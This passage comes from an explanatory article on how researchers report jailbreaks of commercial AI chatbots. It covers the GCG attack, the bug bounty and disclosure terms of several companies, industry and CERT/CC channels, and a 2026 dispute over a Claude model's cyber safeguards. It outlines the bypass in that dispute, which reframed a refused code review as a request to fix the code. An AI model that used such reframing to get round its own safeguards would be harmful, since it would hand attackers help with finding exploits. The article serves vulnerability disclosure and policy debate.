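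Rando accepts that commercial systems have become more robust, but attributes most of the improvement to closed products with many components, which are hard for outsiders to study. Rando thinks nobody has solved the underlying problem of making a model withstand the worst input an attacker can find. Automated attacks have also improved. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced one that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

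## How can a flaw shared by several companies' models be reported now?

Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' chatbots still has to report it to each company separately. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept such reports, but their public bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, exclude most jailbreaks. The largest developers have agreed to warn one another about serious flaws, but outsiders cannot use that arrangement directly. The closest thing to a shared contact is CERT/CC, which already coordinates the reporting of flaws that affect many software vendors.

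### What the companies offered in July 2023

OpenAI opened its bug bounty on 11 April 2023, about three months before the GCG researchers contacted the company. Rewards ran from $200 to $6,500 per flaw, with a maximum of $20,000, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*. OpenAI would not pay for problems with the content of a model's answers unless they also affected the security of one of its services. It said model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and asked people to report them on a separate form. GCG fits that description, so the researchers could have used the form but could not have expected a reward.

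OpenAI also barred people from publishing what they submitted to the bounty. Moussouris told TechTarget that this was "shortsighted", because the public should know about risky flaws that a company chooses not to fix. If the bounty had covered jailbreaks, the GCG team would have had to choose between seeking a reward and publishing its paper.

Google (2023) published its reward criteria for generative AI in October, after the GCG paper. It excluded jailbreaks that affect only the user's own session from rewards, and directed reports of harmful answers to a separate channel. But it would pay for methods of extracting sensitive training data. Anthropic announced an invitation-only bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024.

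None of these channels would have passed a warning from one company to another. On 21 July 2023, six days before the GCG paper came out, leading AI developers made voluntary commitments at the White House, including a promise to advance "the discovery of vulnerabilities in AI systems", as Hansen put it in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*. Anthropic later wrote in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* that developers needed a way to disclose significant risks to each other and that it was piloting one with other labs.

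### Where to report a jailbreak now

Suppose a researcher finds a new automated attack that works on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's current chatbot, Gemini. The companies' published terms give the researcher these options.

| Company | Route for most jailbreaks | Special programmes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A safety channel separate from the public bounties | A private bounty for universal jailbreaks on biological threats |
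| Anthropic | Email | A programme for jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and a form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats |
| Google | Feedback tools inside its products | None in its AI bounty |

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems that are not ordinary security flaws. It covers prompt injection that hijacks another person's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". GCG had no such steps in 2023, so it would not have qualified. Someone who found a similar attack today would have a better chance of qualifying by showing that it can hijack another person's agent.

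Google launched a dedicated AI bug bounty in October 2025 that excluded jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still wants jailbreaks reported, but through the feedback tools in its products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Such tools are a poor way to report a method that can produce thousands of bad answers, though they suit a user who has seen one.

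Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its public bounty and gives an email address for reporting them. Another Anthropic page lists a different address for the same purpose. The company's form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats is in *Public Vulnerability Reporting*.

Companies pay for jailbreaks when they can define the target in advance. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers must apply to take part, and the jailbreak has to pass OpenAI's test. In the 2025 version, a single prompt had to make GPT-5 answer ten questions (OpenAI, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, 2025). An earlier Anthropic challenge drew 339 participants and paid four teams $55,000 in total (HackerOne, *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*). Someone who found a general attack could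 enter such a contest, but would first have to adapt the attack to one company's test.

### Who decides when to publish

Anthropic asks people who report security flaws not to tell anyone else about them until it has given written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving it. It also promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. A researcher could therefore tell OpenAI that an attack works on ChatGPT, but might break Anthropic's rules by adding that it also works on Claude.

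OpenAI (2025), in its policy on catalogue numbers for security flaws, similarly asks finders to keep a flaw private until it has a fix or "sufficient mitigation". It then agrees a timeline with the finder. If nobody knows how to fix the flaw, a finder who follows this rule could wait indefinitely, unless OpenAI accepts a partial defence as sufficient.

Both companies wrote these terms for ordinary security flaws, and it is unclear how far they apply to a jailbreak reported by email. That uncertainty affects safe harbour, a developer's promise not to sue or suspend people who test its systems in good faith. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its policy, but Anthropic itself decides who has followed it. The promise includes nothing about suspending their accounts.

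Someone who finds a flaw and has not signed a non-disclosure agreement can still publish without permission, as the GCG team could. OpenAI's private bounty requires participants to sign one. The 2025 agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications with OpenAI. If the current agreement is as broad, a participant could not warn Google about a shared jailbreak without OpenAI's consent, so the finder would be wise to contact the other companies before applying.

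There are good reasons for secrecy. A prompt that reliably gets a model to help with biological weapons is dangerous, and so are the answers it produces. Newspapers reprinted a GCG suffix on the day of publication, and a similar leak today could do far more harm. But a secrecy agreement with no end date also lets a company leave a flaw unfixed without its customers knowing, and stops outside researchers from checking whether a defence works. Setting a fixed date for publishing the general finding, with the dangerous prompts removed, would preserve most of the protection. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers such a date in these terms.

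Three days' notice would be no easier for the companies to handle now. OpenAI and Anthropic both aim to acknowledge a security report within three business days, so with the same notice today, the GCG paper could come out before either had replied.

### Who warns the other developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 26 July 2023, the day before the GCG paper came out. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum said that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in advanced AI. The agreement is meant for flaws such as a jailbreak that works on several members' models.

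However, the agreement is between the companies. An outsider can report a jailbreak to one member and ask it to tell the rest, but cannot make sure that it does. Developers outside the Forum, including the makers of many open-weight models, would not get the warning this way. In 2023 the agreement might have helped OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compare defences, but not the smaller developers whose models the GCG team had also jailbroken.

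CERT/CC accepts reports from outsiders and has no stake in any one chatbot. It can also settle when to publish, since it normally does so 45 days after first contacting the vendor, whether or not a fix exists. The objection is that jailbreaks do not belong in a system built for software flaws. OpenAI's policy on CVE numbers excludes jailbreaks, and the company generally does not request numbers for flaws on its own servers either. A CVE entry would be of little use to ChatGPT's users because they have nothing to install.

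Someone who finds a jailbreak that affects several companies' models can already report it to CERT/CC. In March 2020, CERT/CC published a note on misclassification, VU#425163, that covered the whole class of attack instead of listing each affected product, even though there was no general fix. In April 2025 it published VU#667211, on two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The GCG researchers could at least have tried reporting to CERT/CC in 2023, since it is part of their own university.

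Kolter, Fredrikson and Zou, who helped write the GCG paper, would need less help reporting such a flaw now, because they have industry contacts that most people who find a jailbreak lack. They later founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses of this kind. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee the following month.

### Three proposals for a better system

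Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Developers would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, and independent reviewers would help decide who qualifies. These promises would have protected the GCG team when it sent hundreds of harmful requests to commercial models, but they would not have helped it decide whom to warn or how long to wait before publishing. Nothing suggests that the team gave the companies so little notice because it feared a lawsuit.

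*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), by Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, addresses what counts as a flaw. Developers would document what a model is for and how it should behave, outsiders could report behaviour that departs from this, and an independent panel would settle disputes. Under these rules, OpenAI could not have rejected a report of GCG as a content problem, because ChatGPT was plainly doing what OpenAI had trained it to refuse. But a panel could not have supplied a fix, and the proposal deals mainly with disputes between a single developer and whoever found the flaw.

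The proposal closest to the GCG case came from a second group led by Longpre, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). The paper cited jailbreaks that transfer between companies' models as a reason for a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection, and a central body that would pass each report to everyone it affects. With such a body, the GCG team could have sent one report in July 2023, and Meta and the developers of Vicuna, Pythia and Falcon would have received it along with OpenAI. There would also have been a record of who knew what and when. However, a report that goes to dozens of developers is more likely to leak.

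### The Claude Fable dispute of June 2026

Governments have also become involved in jailbreak reports, and in the dispute over Claude Fable 5 a private report reached the White House within days. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of them and promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies'.

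Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two differing accounts of the next day. An administration official said that the government had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, while an Anthropic source described a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to cooperate and that the government acted reluctantly.

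Early that evening the Commerce Department issued its order on foreign nationals' access. The order imposed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected organisations could use. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

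Anthropic had asked Moussouris to review Amazon's report, and she described its contents in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model code that contained known or deliberately planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it. The researchers then turned its output, partly by hand, into scripts for testing the repairs. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws to exploit. Moussouris still did not consider this a bypass of the safeguards.

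People familiar with Amazon's concerns gave Axios a more worrying account, in which the jailbreak let Fable write proofs of concept, programs that demonstrate how to exploit a flaw (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed one such case in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It then gave the same task to eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all produced the same demonstration.

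Kahn (2026) reported in *'Fix this code'* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Their number is weaker evidence than it seems, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. Anthropic had also chosen her as a reviewer. The comparison with other models is better evidence, even though Anthropic ran it, because it addresses what an attacker would gain. Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities, but the officials' letter gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

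The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt at a fix would weaken the model for defenders.

The government restricted one company's models over something that its competitors' models could also do, and a report of a shared jailbreak that names only one product may have the same result. Anthropic has since promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, so anyone who reports one to the company should expect officials to hear about it.

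### How to judge a jailbreak's severity

The dispute was partly about severity, which the industry had no common way to measure. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by how much new capability they give an attacker, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily an attacker can find them.

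If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, scoring stops and the rating is 0. That seems right for Amazon's finding, if Anthropic's tests are sound. But if the same approach had applied to other kinds of harm in 2023, GCG would probably have scored 0 too, because the chatbots of the time offered little that people could not find online. The scale measures what a jailbreak can do today, and GCG mattered mostly for what it implied about later models. Anthropic does let assessors raise a rating when no fix is likely soon, and GCG would have met that condition.

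The scale also gives a jailbreak no points for ease of discovery if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, since attackers cannot use a jailbreak they do not know about. But a company that prioritizes by total score may deal with published jailbreaks before confidential ones.
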